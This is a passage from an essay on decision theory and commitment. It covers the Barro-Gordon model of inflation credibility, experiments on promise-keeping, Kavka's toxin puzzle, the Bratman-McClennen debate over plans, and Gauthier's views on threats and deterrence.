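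The loss can be large. In one of their simulations, officials set a tax credit for business investment, watched firms adjust, re-estimated how firms behave and set the credit again. The first two rounds improved results, but performance then declined, and the policy the officials finally settled on was clearly worse than never varying the credit.

### An inflation rate that nobody wants

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, using a diagram. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave a version that is easy to work through with numbers. If we set their parameter for the cost of inflation to 1, society's loss in a year is

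L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is the inflation rate, πᵉ is the rate people expected, and b is the value of each percentage point of surprise inflation. Inflation is harmful in itself, and increasingly so as it rises. But unexpected inflation has benefits. It can raise employment, for instance when firms and workers have already fixed prices and wages, and it reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculate that one point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of the American public debt, then around $1 trillion, by about $10 billion.

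In this example, b is 4. Once people have formed their expectations, raising inflation slightly from π adds to the loss at the rate π and reduces it at the rate 4, so the official does best to choose 4% whatever people expect. The table gives society's loss in the four main cases, where a negative loss is a gain.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0% | 0 | 16 |
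| Government chooses 4% | −8 | 8 |

Choosing 4% lowers the loss by 8 in both columns. People who understand this expect 4%, so a government that chooses afresh each year has a loss of 8, because it gets the inflation without the benefits of surprise. If it promised zero inflation, people believed it and it kept its word, the loss would be 0. If it broke the promise after people had believed it, the loss would be ½ × 16 − 4 × 4 = −8.

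People forming expectations about inflation are in the driver's position. Expecting zero inflation is like giving the hitchhiker a lift, keeping it at zero afterwards is like paying, and raising it to 4% is like refusing to pay. An official who is certain that people expect zero faces a loss of 0 if she keeps inflation there and −8 if she raises it, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should raise it. But people who foresee this never expect zero.

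The driver and the hitchhiker have opposed interests over the fare, whereas Barro and Gordon's official wants what the public wants. Taxes and unemployment benefits have kept employment below the level that would be best for everyone, so the public also gains from surprise inflation. But each person tries to forecast inflation correctly, and together they make the surprise impossible, so electing kinder officials would not help.

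Kydland and Prescott say it is enough for people to predict policy in part. Suppose people expect only half the inflation the government is going to create. If it chooses 4%, they expect 2%, and the loss is 8 − 8 = 0. If it chooses 2%, they expect 1%, and the loss is 2 − 4 = −2. The best policy is below 4% as long as expectations respond at all to what the government will do. Similarly, the hitchhiker does better to be someone who pays, even if the driver is a mediocre judge of faces.

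### Binding the government

The usual remedy is to precommit. On the flood plain, a law against building would be enough. Kydland and Prescott also suggest that workers who control a government might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing the wealth of the rich, because people who expect to keep their wealth save more, and the extra capital raises wages.

A contract can do the same for inflation. If the official must pay a penalty that adds 10 to her loss whenever inflation is above zero, breaking the promise gives her a loss of −8 + 10 = 2. Keeping it gives her a loss of 0, which is now the smaller of the two. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes such precommitments as long-term agreements between the government and the private sector.

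Kydland and Prescott themselves propose that the legislature set monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The delay removes the temptation without a penalty. If people have time to adjust to any change before it happens, expected and actual inflation are equal, the loss is ½π², and an official has no reason to choose anything but zero inflation.

Many governments instead hand monetary policy to an independent central bank. In Barro and Gordon's model, this helps only if the bank's governor values surprise inflation less than the ministers do. The ministers give it a weight of 4, and an independent governor who did the same would also choose 4% inflation. A governor who gives it a weight of 1 will choose 1%. People will expect that, and society's loss will be ½ instead of 8.

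Like Ulysses's ropes, these devices are compatible with Guaranteed Payoffs. By the time the official has to act, breaking the promise is either impossible or worse for her than keeping it.

Binding rules can be too rigid. As the St. Louis Fed notes, a strict rule against bailouts would leave people to fend for themselves even when a river that seldom floods sweeps away their homes. One answer is a rule that varies with circumstances. Suppose b is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and officials learn which only after people have formed their expectations. In Barro and Gordon's model, the best policy is 2% inflation when b is 6 and 2% deflation when b is 2, so people expect zero inflation on average. The loss is −10 in the first case and 6 in the second. It averages −2, which is lower than the loss of 0 under constant prices.

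When b is 2, however, officials must bring about a deflation that costs 6, even though they could keep prices constant at a cost of 0. Barro and Gordon call this biting the bullet. The deflation has no immediate benefit, but it keeps expected inflation low enough to make surprise inflation very valuable when b is 6. Even a flexible rule can therefore require a step that officials would refuse to take if they were not bound by it.

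### Reputation

Even without a binding rule, a government may keep its promises because it will need people to believe it again. In Barro and Gordon's model, people trust the inflation rate the government announces as long as last year's rate was what they expected. Otherwise, they expect 4% for one year and then trust the government's announcements again.

Suppose the government has promised zero inflation, and it counts a loss next year as 0.9 of the same loss this year. Breaking the promise gains it 8 now but leads to a loss of 8 next year, when keeping the promise would have led to a loss of 0. Next year's loss counts as 7.2 now, which is less than the gain, so the government would break the promise, and people who can work this out will not believe the promise.

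They could believe a promise of slightly higher inflation, because the government would gain less by breaking it. If δ is the weight that the government gives to next year, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is

π* = b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With b = 4 and a weight on next year of δ = 0.9, the lowest inflation rate a government can credibly promise is about 0.21%. At that rate, the immediate gain from breaking the promise and the later loss are both about 7.18. The yearly loss from keeping it is about 0.02, so reputation achieves almost as much as a binding rule. If δ is only 0.5, the lowest credible rate rises to 1.33% and the yearly loss to about 0.89.

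These figures depend on how long people stay suspicious. If they expected 4% for two years after a broken promise, the government would lose 7.2 + 6.48 = 13.68 by breaking a promise of zero inflation, so it would keep its word. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to predict which pattern of trust and punishment would arise.

Keeping a promise to protect one's reputation is also consistent with Guaranteed Payoffs. The official gives up a gain this year to avoid a loss next year that matters to her at least as much, so she is not choosing the worse option if we include both years in the payoffs.

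The remedy fails in this model if everyone knows when the dealings will end. In the last year, the government has no future trust to lose, so it will choose 4% and people will expect 4%. People will expect this however the government behaved the year before, so it has nothing to lose in the second-to-last year either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

The hitchhiker has neither remedy. If she could leave her passport with the driver until she paid, a follower of CDT would pay too.

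An official in her final year is in much the same position if no rule binds her and the public has trusted her. A follower of FDT would keep inflation at zero because she would reason that people's expectations depended on how officials like her decide. Kydland and Prescott recommend choosing a policy by how well it works overall, as defenders of policy rules do, but they rely on institutions rather than on this kind of reasoning to make officials follow it. Their result shows that a government needs some way to make its promises credible, but not that an official has a reason to keep a promise when nothing binds her.

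### What people do with a bare promise

In the laboratory, researchers can remove both remedies and observe whether people keep their word. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which pairs of strangers played a game once. The first player could stay out, and both would receive $5. If she went in, the second player could either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. Because a roll could fail, a first player who got nothing could not tell whether her partner had rolled.

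In some sessions, the second player could first send the first player a written message. This raised the share of second players who chose to roll from 44% to 67%. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, it raised the share from 25% to 49%. Messages from the first player did not increase rolling.

Charness and Dufwenberg sorted the second players' handwritten messages by whether they stated an intention to roll. Across both versions, 79% of the people who made such a promise chose to roll, compared with 33% of those who didn't. Of the first players who received a promise, 79% went in, compared with 37% of the others. First players were right to rely on a stranger's promise. A roll paid them $10 on average, so going in was worth about $7.90 after a promise and about $3.30 without one.

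*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to test whether the second players kept their promises because they worried about what the experimenters would think of them. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, which suggests that this worry was not the reason.

It is less clear that promising makes people more trustworthy. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports that average cooperation did not fall in a control treatment where people could send messages but not promises. The paper concludes that people who were going to cooperate anyway were simply more likely to promise. This may not matter to someone in the driver's position, who only needs to know whom to trust.

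Broader research on communication agrees with the Santa Barbara results. Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. However, it covers all kinds of communication, not just promises.

A much larger recent experiment found smaller effects. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, recruited 3,003 people online for a game with five players in a fixed order. Each player could either take a payment, which ended the game, or pass. The payment rose from 10 points for the first player to 50 for the last. If someone took it, the other players got 5 points each, and if everyone passed, each player got 30. The last player therefore gave up 20 points by passing, and the third and fourth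 could not earn more by passing than by taking.

Without promises, 61% of players chose to pass. When every player after the first had to tell the player before them whether they promised to pass or to take, the share rose to 69%. It was 64% when promises were optional and 60% when they cost 5 points, neither of which differed significantly from the result without promises. In all three arrangements, between 78% and 82% of those who promised to pass did so, so Casal and colleagues conclude that the effect of promises depended on how many people made them.

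At first sight, the people who kept their word in these experiments seem to have chosen the worse option. The second players in Santa Barbara decided without knowing whether their partners had gone in, so they were not strictly choosing under certainty. But keeping the $14 could never have earned them less than rolling.

The second players may have cared about more than money. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that people feel guilty when they think they are letting someone down. Let τ be the second player's estimate of the probability her partner gave to her rolling, and let γ be her sensitivity to guilt. Keeping the money is then worth 14 − 10γτ to her and rolling is worth 10, so she rolls if γτ is greater than 0.4. A promise can lead her to roll by raising τ. Consistent with this, second players who chose to roll gave higher estimates of how much first players had trusted them.

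Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in expectations could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. On either explanation, rolling can have the higher utility, in which case Guaranteed Payoffs recommends it.

Experimenters looking for a counterexample to the principle would need to find someone who keeps her promise even though breaking it would be better for her, counting the guilt she would feel and the value she places on her word. They can observe what she chose and how much money it cost her, but they can't tell from this whether she is such a person. Even if they found many such people, a defender of Guaranteed Payoffs could say that those people were all making the same mistake.

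## The toxin puzzle: intending what one will have no reason to do

The people who kept their promises in the Santa Barbara experiment may have done so because they would have felt guilty about letting a partner down. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which nobody else loses anything if the agent abandons her plan.

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka imagines a billionaire with a vial of toxin that makes anyone who drinks it painfully ill for a day but isn't life-threatening and has no lasting effects. The billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind after she receives it.

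She signs, expecting to take the money and leave the toxin. Then she realises that if she still expects this at midnight, she will not intend to drink. She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, so she considers drinking it. But by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will not change that. She thinks of forming the intention now and changing her mind after midnight, but someone who plans to change her mind does not have the intention either.

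The contract forbids her to hire a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink, to sign an agreement giving her assets to the political party she likes least if she fails, or to have a hypnotist plant the intention. Kavka also denies her any evidence that drinkers get paid. Either she is the first person to receive the offer, or past winners drank less often than past losers.

Parfit's driver studies the hitchhiker's face only to find out whether she will pay, whereas the billionaire pays for the intention itself and does not care whether the agent drinks the toxin. Suppose the illness is as bad for the agent as losing $10,000, and dollars again stand for utility. If she forms the intention and drinks, she gets 990,000. If she forms it and doesn't drink, she gets 1,000,000, and if she does neither, she gets 0. By the afternoon she knows her bank balance, and drinking will lower her payoff by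 10,000 whatever that balance is, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should not drink.

The principle allows her to form the intention. If she can simply choose to have it at midnight, she should, because she will be at least 990,000 better off whatever she does the next day. The puzzle is whether she can choose to have it, and do so rationally, when she knows she will have no reason to drink.

### Why the intention is hard to form

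Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, such as its good consequences, rather than a command that the agent could simply give herself at midnight. He argues that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The agent in his story has strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He therefore thinks it is useless for her to grit her teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" over and over, as she ends up doing.

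Philosophers disagree about whether the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular account on which only a reason to drink can be a reason to intend to drink, so the money is a reason of the wrong kind. On that account, an agent who fails to form the intention overlooks no reason to form it. Morauta (2010) defends what he calls state-based reasons, which are reasons to intend an act that are not reasons to perform it. If such reasons exist, the agent is like someone with stage fright, who has an excellent reason to be calm but can't become calm just by considering it.

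An agent with a false belief could easily win the money. If she misread the contract and thought the billionaire would pay her for drinking, then at midnight she would sincerely intend to drink, and the money would already be in her account when she discovered her mistake the next day. Kavka says that in cases like this either the act is irrational, the intention is irrational or the agent's beliefs are inaccurate.

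Kavka's explanation assumes that she will have no reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon. If adopting a plan could give her a reason to carry it out, she could foresee that reason at midnight, and the intention would be no harder to form than any other. He does not argue for this assumption at length. Michael Bratman defends it with a theory of what plans are for, and Edward McClennen rejects it.

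### Bratman on when to stick to a plan

Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that people make plans because deliberation takes time and they need to coordinate with others and with themselves. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and to see an old friend that afternoon, so he can ignore the afternoon limousine to the airport and only has to choose between a cab and the bus. Plans would not help him if he kept reconsidering them.

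A person can therefore reasonably carry out an intention that she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it. Suppose she arrives at the theatre and finds that tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose a concert instead, but rearranging her evening could be more trouble than it is worth. She can't work this out every time something changes, so she relies on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve her in the long run.

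This seems to justify drinking the toxin, because a habit of not reconsidering such plans would be worth a million dollars. Bratman avoids this result by applying to habits an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules with the best consequences. Smart called it superstitious "rule-worship" to accept a rule for its consequences and then obey it when one can see that breaking it would have better ones. Bratman says that an agent must reconsider her plan once it is obvious to her that she would do better to drop it, even counting the cost of rethinking it, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. This is obvious to an agent deciding whether to drink the toxin, because by then the money has already been paid or withheld.

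Bratman also holds that nobody should form an intention she believes she ought to abandon when the time comes. Holton (2009) presents this as the *linking principle* in the lecture notes *Strength of Will*. By this principle, the midnight intention is irrational even for someone who could form it, whereas Kavka mainly doubts that anyone could.

The linking principle causes difficulties when an agent faces temptation. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman describes someone who likes to work after dinner and knows that a second glass of wine would stop her. She prefers a pattern of one glass to a pattern of two, but in the middle of each dinner she briefly prefers a second glass, just this once. If her ranking at that moment is all that counts, she ought to drink it, and by the linking principle she could not rationally have resolved to stop at one. Bratman wants willpower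 to be rational here without making it rational to drink the toxin.

His solution is the *no-regret condition*. An agent can rationally stick to a resolution against her present ranking only if she expects that, when the plan is over, she would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given in. The diner meets both requirements, but the agent with the toxin meets neither, because drinking it would give her a day of pain and no benefit, while not drinking it would leave her rich and well.

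Someone who drank the toxin might say that she is glad she did, since only a person who would drink could have won the money. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman considers only her decision in the afternoon, when she knew that the money was already hers, so he expects her to regret drinking. Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* quotes a passage in which David Gauthier instead compares keeping the commitment with never having made it.

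Bratman gives expected regret this importance because a planner normally identifies with how she will see things later. Her present ranking usually overrides an old plan, but it can lose this authority if she knows she will later reject it. The diner's wish for a second glass conflicts with what she thinks before and after dinner, but the agent in the toxin puzzle has the same ranking throughout. At midnight, in the afternoon and the next day, she prefers having the million dollars without the illness.

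Holton describes a case that the no-regret condition seems to get wrong. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and whichever of them he is with, he vows to stay with her. He clearly ought to pick one and stick to his choice. But if he is contented by nature, he will not regret switching, and if he is discontented, he will be unhappy whomever he ends up with, so persisting fails the condition either way. If persisting is nevertheless rational, Bratman cannot prove that drinking the toxin is irrational just by showing that it fails the condition too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman himself allows that regret can be misguided.

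His stronger point is that the agent's ranking never changes. The same is true of Parfit's hitchhiker, who always prefers a free lift to one she pays for. By Bratman's reasoning, she should keep her $1,000, at least if the payoffs already include whatever keeping a promise is worth to her.

### McClennen's resolute choice

In McClennen's slight variation on Kavka's case, as Bratman reports it, the machine also tests whether the agent has the capacity to act on her plan, meaning that she will not later reconsider and abandon it. In Kavka's version, someone who sincerely intended to drink and then unexpectedly changed her mind would do best, with 1,000,000. In McClennen's, the billionaire pays only people who will drink, which makes the case very similar to the hitchhiker's with a perfectly accurate driver.

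A sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink, so she rules out the plan to drink and ends up with 0. A resolute chooser adopts the plan, passes the test, drinks the toxin and ends up with 990,000. They rank the outcomes the same way, and at every point from midnight onwards the sophisticated chooser would rather have the 990,000. She does worse by her own standards, although she makes no mistake about the facts and her tastes don't change.

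McClennen concludes that resolute choice is the rational approach here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Gauthier take rationality to consist in following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns. One possible procedure is to always choose the act that best serves one's concerns, but people who follow it don't get the million. On this view, an agent who did well to adopt the plan to drink the toxin is rationally required to drink it.

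On his view, a resolute chooser keeps a plan only when both her earlier and later selves can reasonably expect to benefit from a policy of keeping such plans. This partly answers Strotz, who saw no reason why a person's earlier self should dictate to her later one. When Strotz's impatient agent waits for the 15, she gives up what she wants now for what she wanted yesterday, but the woman facing the vial has a million dollars that she would not have had if she were the kind of person who reconsiders.

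McClennen argues that Bratman should agree with him. Bratman values stable intentions partly because they help a person coordinate with her future self, and the agent at midnight needs this kind of cooperation from her afternoon self. A habit of not reconsidering would give it to her. Bratman accepts that coordination has benefits beyond saving effort, but replies that McClennen's argument works only without the limit Bratman imposed to meet Smart's objection. The resolute agent has to approve of a policy because of its consequences while seeing that following it now will have bad consequences.

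McClennen must therefore assume that a policy's benefits make it rational to perform the acts it calls for, including those that do no good themselves. Without this assumption, Parfit could accept that resolute people do better and still call the drinking irrational. McClennen must also assume that a rational agent can act on a plan when nothing else favours the act. The agent has to see that drinking will cost her 10,000 and gain her nothing, and drink because she planned to.

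Elsewhere, McClennen describes the arrangement as a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman objects that each party to a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does, and the earlier self is no longer around when the later one has to perform. This is especially clear in the toxin puzzle, since the later self already has the money before she has to drink.

Bratman thinks McClennen's theory may be right for designing an artificial planner, because engineers can give a machine whichever habits work best in the long run without having to justify each resulting act. But a person who reflects on both her habits and what she is about to do has to be able to justify both.

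### Separability

If the agent considers only what can still happen, she has no reason to drink. *Separability* is the principle that what someone should choose at a node depends only on the part of the decision tree still ahead. To apply it, we discard everything before the node and treat the rest as a new problem. Suppose a woman who has never heard of the billionaire wakes up with a million dollars in her account and a vial of toxin on the table. She shouldn't drink it. In the afternoon, the resolute agent has the same options with the same results, so according to separability she shouldn't drink it either.

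Anyone who accepts separability and thinks that an agent facing a single choice under certainty should take the best-paying option must also accept Guaranteed Payoffs for later choices. But separability also applies when the agent is uncertain. The resolute gambler with the urn violates separability without violating Guaranteed Payoffs, since she bets on blue only because she planned to and would choose amber if offered the same bet with no history.

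The economist Peter Hammond defended separability in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), starting from the idea that only consequences matter in judging what to do. If so, an agent should behave the same way from a given node onwards whether that node begins the tree or comes late in a larger one, because the available consequences are the same. Hammond proved that anyone who does this in every finite tree must have a consistent ranking of her options and obey the independence axiom. This axiom says that if she prefers one prize to another, she must also prefer a chance of the first to an equal chance of the second when both gambles otherwise give the same result. The cautious gambler breaks a closely related rule, because she prefers blue to amber when both bets also win on green, but prefers amber to blue once she knows that the ball isn't green.

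Johan Gustafsson relies on separability in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a money-pump argument. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to trade a computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100. He trades C for B, B for A, and A for C, which leaves him with the computer he started with and $97. Philosophers who use the argument conclude that Alex's circular preferences are irrational.

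A resolute Alex could keep these preferences and avoid the loss by planning to stop when he has A and then turning down the third exchange, even though he would rather have C. Gustafsson's principle rules this out, because it implies that the rational status of a choice cannot depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. If the third exchange would be rational for someone who had just inherited computer A, it is rational for Alex.

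McClennen replies that Hammond's argument combines two requirements. An agent's later choice should match what she would choose if she faced the rest of the tree as a new problem, and it should also match her plan. When these conflict, a sophisticated chooser changes her plan to fit the later choice, while a resolute chooser keeps to her plan. Even if only consequences matter, it doesn't follow that an agent should change her plan, since the resolute chooser may get better consequences. McClennen also denies that the woman who wakes up beside the vial is in the same position as the agent who planned to drink from it, because the woman has no plan.

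This is a good reply to Hammond, because it is awkward to defend separability on the grounds that only consequences matter when accepting it costs the agent 990,000. But the loss comes from the machine's prediction of how she will choose in the afternoon. If the machine made a mistake and she got the money anyway, accepting separability would save her 10,000. McClennen compares whole courses of action, while Hammond and Gustafsson compare only what the agent can still bring about. McClennen's other point, that the agent has a plan and the other woman doesn't, is true, but he still has to explain why a plan matters once the agent has nothing left to gain by keeping it.

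### Does an earlier plan have any authority?

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that an earlier intention to drink the toxin has no rational authority over the later choice. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that rationality requires a person's attitudes to fit together only at a given time. Her beliefs about what she thought or wanted at other times should matter to her in the same way as her beliefs about what other people think or want. He holds this partly because he thinks rational choice should not depend on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine replaced the agent with two exact copies after midnight. On Hedden's view, neither copy would need to work out whether she was the person who had formed the intention before deciding whether to drink the toxin.

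DiGiovanni, who rejects dynamic consistency on these grounds, adds that a person's selves at two times largely share values but have different evidence. Each self chooses only its own act, so a sequence that turns out badly by their shared standards is the joint result of two decisions, and neither self could entirely control it. He argues that intending to do something tomorrow does not oblige tomorrow's self to do it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

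Defenders of paying often ask why the hitchhiker doesn't just pay, since she would have accepted a costly device that forced her to. In reply, DiGiovanni imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the hitchhiker does, finds her in the city with the driver. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that the mother burn $5. It would be strange to ask why the mother doesn't just burn the money, and DiGiovanni thinks it is equally strange to ask why the hitchhiker doesn't just pay. The driver's decision did depend on what the hitchhiker would do and had nothing to do with her mother, but DiGiovanni can answer that neither woman can affect that decision now.

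The toxin puzzle is also a harder case for him because the agent's evidence barely changes. He separates a person's selves because they have different evidence, so that none of them has a privileged standpoint. But at midnight the agent already knows what the afternoon will be like, and all she learns in between is whether she passed the test. So he has to rely on the claim that a person can decide only what to do at the present moment. McClennen would dispute this, since he thinks she can settle at midnight what she will do in the afternoon.

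They disagree less in practice than in theory. DiGiovanni says that if someone can psychologically bind her later self to a valuable plan, she ought to, so at midnight both he and McClennen would tell the agent to make sure that she will drink. But DiGiovanni doubts that she can do this merely by intending it. He thinks that people who carry out unwelcome plans usually do so because they have some reason to when the time comes. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym would find it harder to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. If resolving to drink meant that the agent would feel worse for not drinking, drinking could have the higher utility, and Guaranteed Payoffs would allow it.

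The case for norms that bind a person over time is stronger when her values don't determine what she should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are so different in value that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Abraham can then reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back when he gets there. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. If the norms of rationality apply only to choices at particular times, neither choice was irrational. Abraham would have avoided this result by following a norm of keeping to a plan unless there is something wrong with it.

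Bratman explains the value of such a norm by comparing a person carrying out a plan with a group acting together. Generations of builders can work together on a cathedral even though the later ones cannot influence the earlier ones, and a person at different times can be related to herself in a similar way. Someone who keeps switching between options like Abraham's may govern herself at each moment but governs herself less well over time. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, bases the stability of intentions on self-trust. An agent who forms an intention expects to keep trusting it until the plan is finished, which makes little sense if she also expects to wonder afterwards how she could have trusted it. Someone who planned to drink the toxin would probably wonder this.

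In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that philosophers have given intentions too large a role in practical rationality and should give the main role back to actions. He and Diana Raffman argue that people don't always need plans to deal with temptation. In their example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent her from finishing, but she has to stop at some point. Her goal of finishing is enough to make stopping in time rational, whether or not she planned when to stop. If they are right, defenders of plans can't rely so heavily on cases of temptation and need cases like Abraham's.

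A norm that kept Abraham to his plan would not be strong enough to make the agent drink the toxin. When Abraham reaches the mountain, he doesn't think that turning back is better than going on, so he can follow his earlier decision without acting against his own judgment. The agent with the toxin thinks that not drinking is better, and she already thought so when she made her plan.

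## Threats that fail and blackmail that has arrived

Someone who drinks Kavka's toxin has gained a million dollars from her plan, but someone who carries out a failed threat has gained nothing from hers. Suppose a president wants to prevent a nuclear attack. If the enemy doesn't attack, her country loses nothing. If the enemy attacks and she doesn't retaliate, her country loses 100. If she does retaliate, the enemy strikes again and her country loses 150 in total. Enemy spies would detect a bluff. If she doesn't intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50% and the expected loss is 50. If she does intend to, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss is 7.5, even counting the extra loss from retaliating.

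The president forms the intention to retaliate, and the enemy attacks anyway. If she retaliates now, her country will lose another 50 and gain nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should not. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has to pay only if her promise worked, she has to follow through only if her threat failed.

### Gauthier's early view

In 1984, David Gauthier argued that someone in the president's position should retaliate. He thought that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it when deterrence fails. In a passage that Parfit quotes, her reason is that she could expect to benefit from deterrence only if she was willing to carry out the threat. Parfit grants this, but asks why she should stick to the policy now.

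Gauthier's answer comes from his theory of *constrained maximisation*, developed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). On this view, people should adopt the dispositions that maximise their utility, and an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. A straightforward maximiser never cooperates, because she gets 1 more by not cooperating, whatever the other person does. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her.

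Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the straightforward maximiser exploits the other 10% of the time. Nobody cooperates in any other meeting. Constrained maximisers then average 1.35 and straightforward maximisers 1.1. If exploitation succeeded 30% of the time, straightforward maximisers would do better, averaging 1.3 against 1.25. The argument therefore works only if people are fairly good at judging each other's dispositions, and Gauthier thought they were.

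The president's disposition to retaliate is also the best one available to her beforehand, so Gauthier applied the same reasoning to her. Other philosophers had tried to separate the intention from the act. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called deterrence "a parent of paradox". He considered situations where a threat works only if the person making it intends to retaliate, although she knows that retaliating would be wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he observes that her intention then seems evil, yet it may prevent a terrible offence without harming anyone. His puzzle is mainly moral. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, points out that even people who judge acts only by their consequences will condemn retaliation that does no good to outweigh its harm.

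In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), David Lewis says we could escape the paradox by concluding either, with Anthony Kenny, that it is wrong to intend to retaliate, or, with Gauthier, that it is right to carry out that intention. Lewis rejects Gauthier's inference. He agrees that intending to retaliate can be rational, but denies that this makes retaliation rational.

Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently call the acts it requires irrational, because that would mean nobody should perform them. Parfit replied, as he did about the drugged man, that such acts are only side-effects of something useful. Deterrence requires the intention to retaliate, but the president would act on it only if deterrence had failed, when retaliating doesn't help. In the example, retaliation accounts for 2.5 of the expected loss of 7.5 and does nothing to reduce the chance of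 an attack.

One can also use Gauthier's link between intention and act against him. If it is rational to intend only what it would be rational to do, and retaliating after a failed threat is irrational, then intending to retaliate was never rational. Gauthier needs some independent reason for starting with the intention rather than the act.

Brams and Kilgour believe his calculation makes sense only if a precommitment ensures that the retaliator will carry out her threats. If the president could install a machine that would retaliate without her, she should, but this leaves open what a president without one should do.

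### Comparing with no commitment at all

Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that an agent should keep a commitment only if she will be at least as well off as she would have expected to be if she had never made one.

He starts with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help her if he expects her to help him in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, and she doesn't care what happens to him. Once he has helped her, returning the favour will take effort and gain her nothing. If she always does what is best for her from the time of choice onward, she can't sincerely promise to help, so they both harvest alone.

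Gauthier considers two simpler tests for when an agent must keep a promise. If she had to keep every sincere promise, she would have to keep a trivial appointment even if she had made it forgetting that she needed the time to prepare for an important interview. If she had to keep only promises that were rational to make, she could offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, take it, and then refuse to pay because she had offered too much. People who knew she followed this rule would not sell her anything.

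She gets the right answer in both cases by comparing the promise with having made none. She should miss the appointment, because she would have been better off promising nothing. She should pay the $100 if the object is worth more than that to her, even though a lower offer would have been better. Gauthier calls a commitment that fails this test foolish, and in that case she should do whatever is best now.

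In his example of a threat, two farmers share a lane. One proposes to stop helping with maintenance because he expects the other to do it alone. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, although this would hurt them both. Suppose shared maintenance is worth 10 to her, maintaining the lane alone is worth 6, and a ruined lane is worth 2. He ignores the threat and stops helping.

The table compares her position with that of the farmer who has promised to help with the harvest. Suppose that getting help and returning it is worth 8 to the farmer, getting help without returning it is worth 10, and harvesting alone is worth 5.

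| Commitment | Keep it | Drop it now | Never made it | Gauthier's test | Guaranteed Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | 8 | 10 | 5 | Keep | Drop |
| Pay the hitchhiker's driver | −1,000 | 0 | −990,000 | Keep | Drop |
| Let the lane fall into disrepair | 2 | 6 | 6 | Drop | Drop |

Once the farmer has had help with her harvest, she knows she will get 10 if she does nothing and 8 if she helps in return. Under Gauthier's test she should help, because 8 is more than 5, so the test violates Guaranteed Payoffs. When the threat over the lane fails, the test is consistent with Guaranteed Payoffs, since she should not carry out a threat that would leave her with 2 when she would have had 6 if she had never made it.

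A single threat can pass the test only if she has misjudged the costs. Without the threat, she would have put up with what the other person does, and she prefers that to carrying out the threat.

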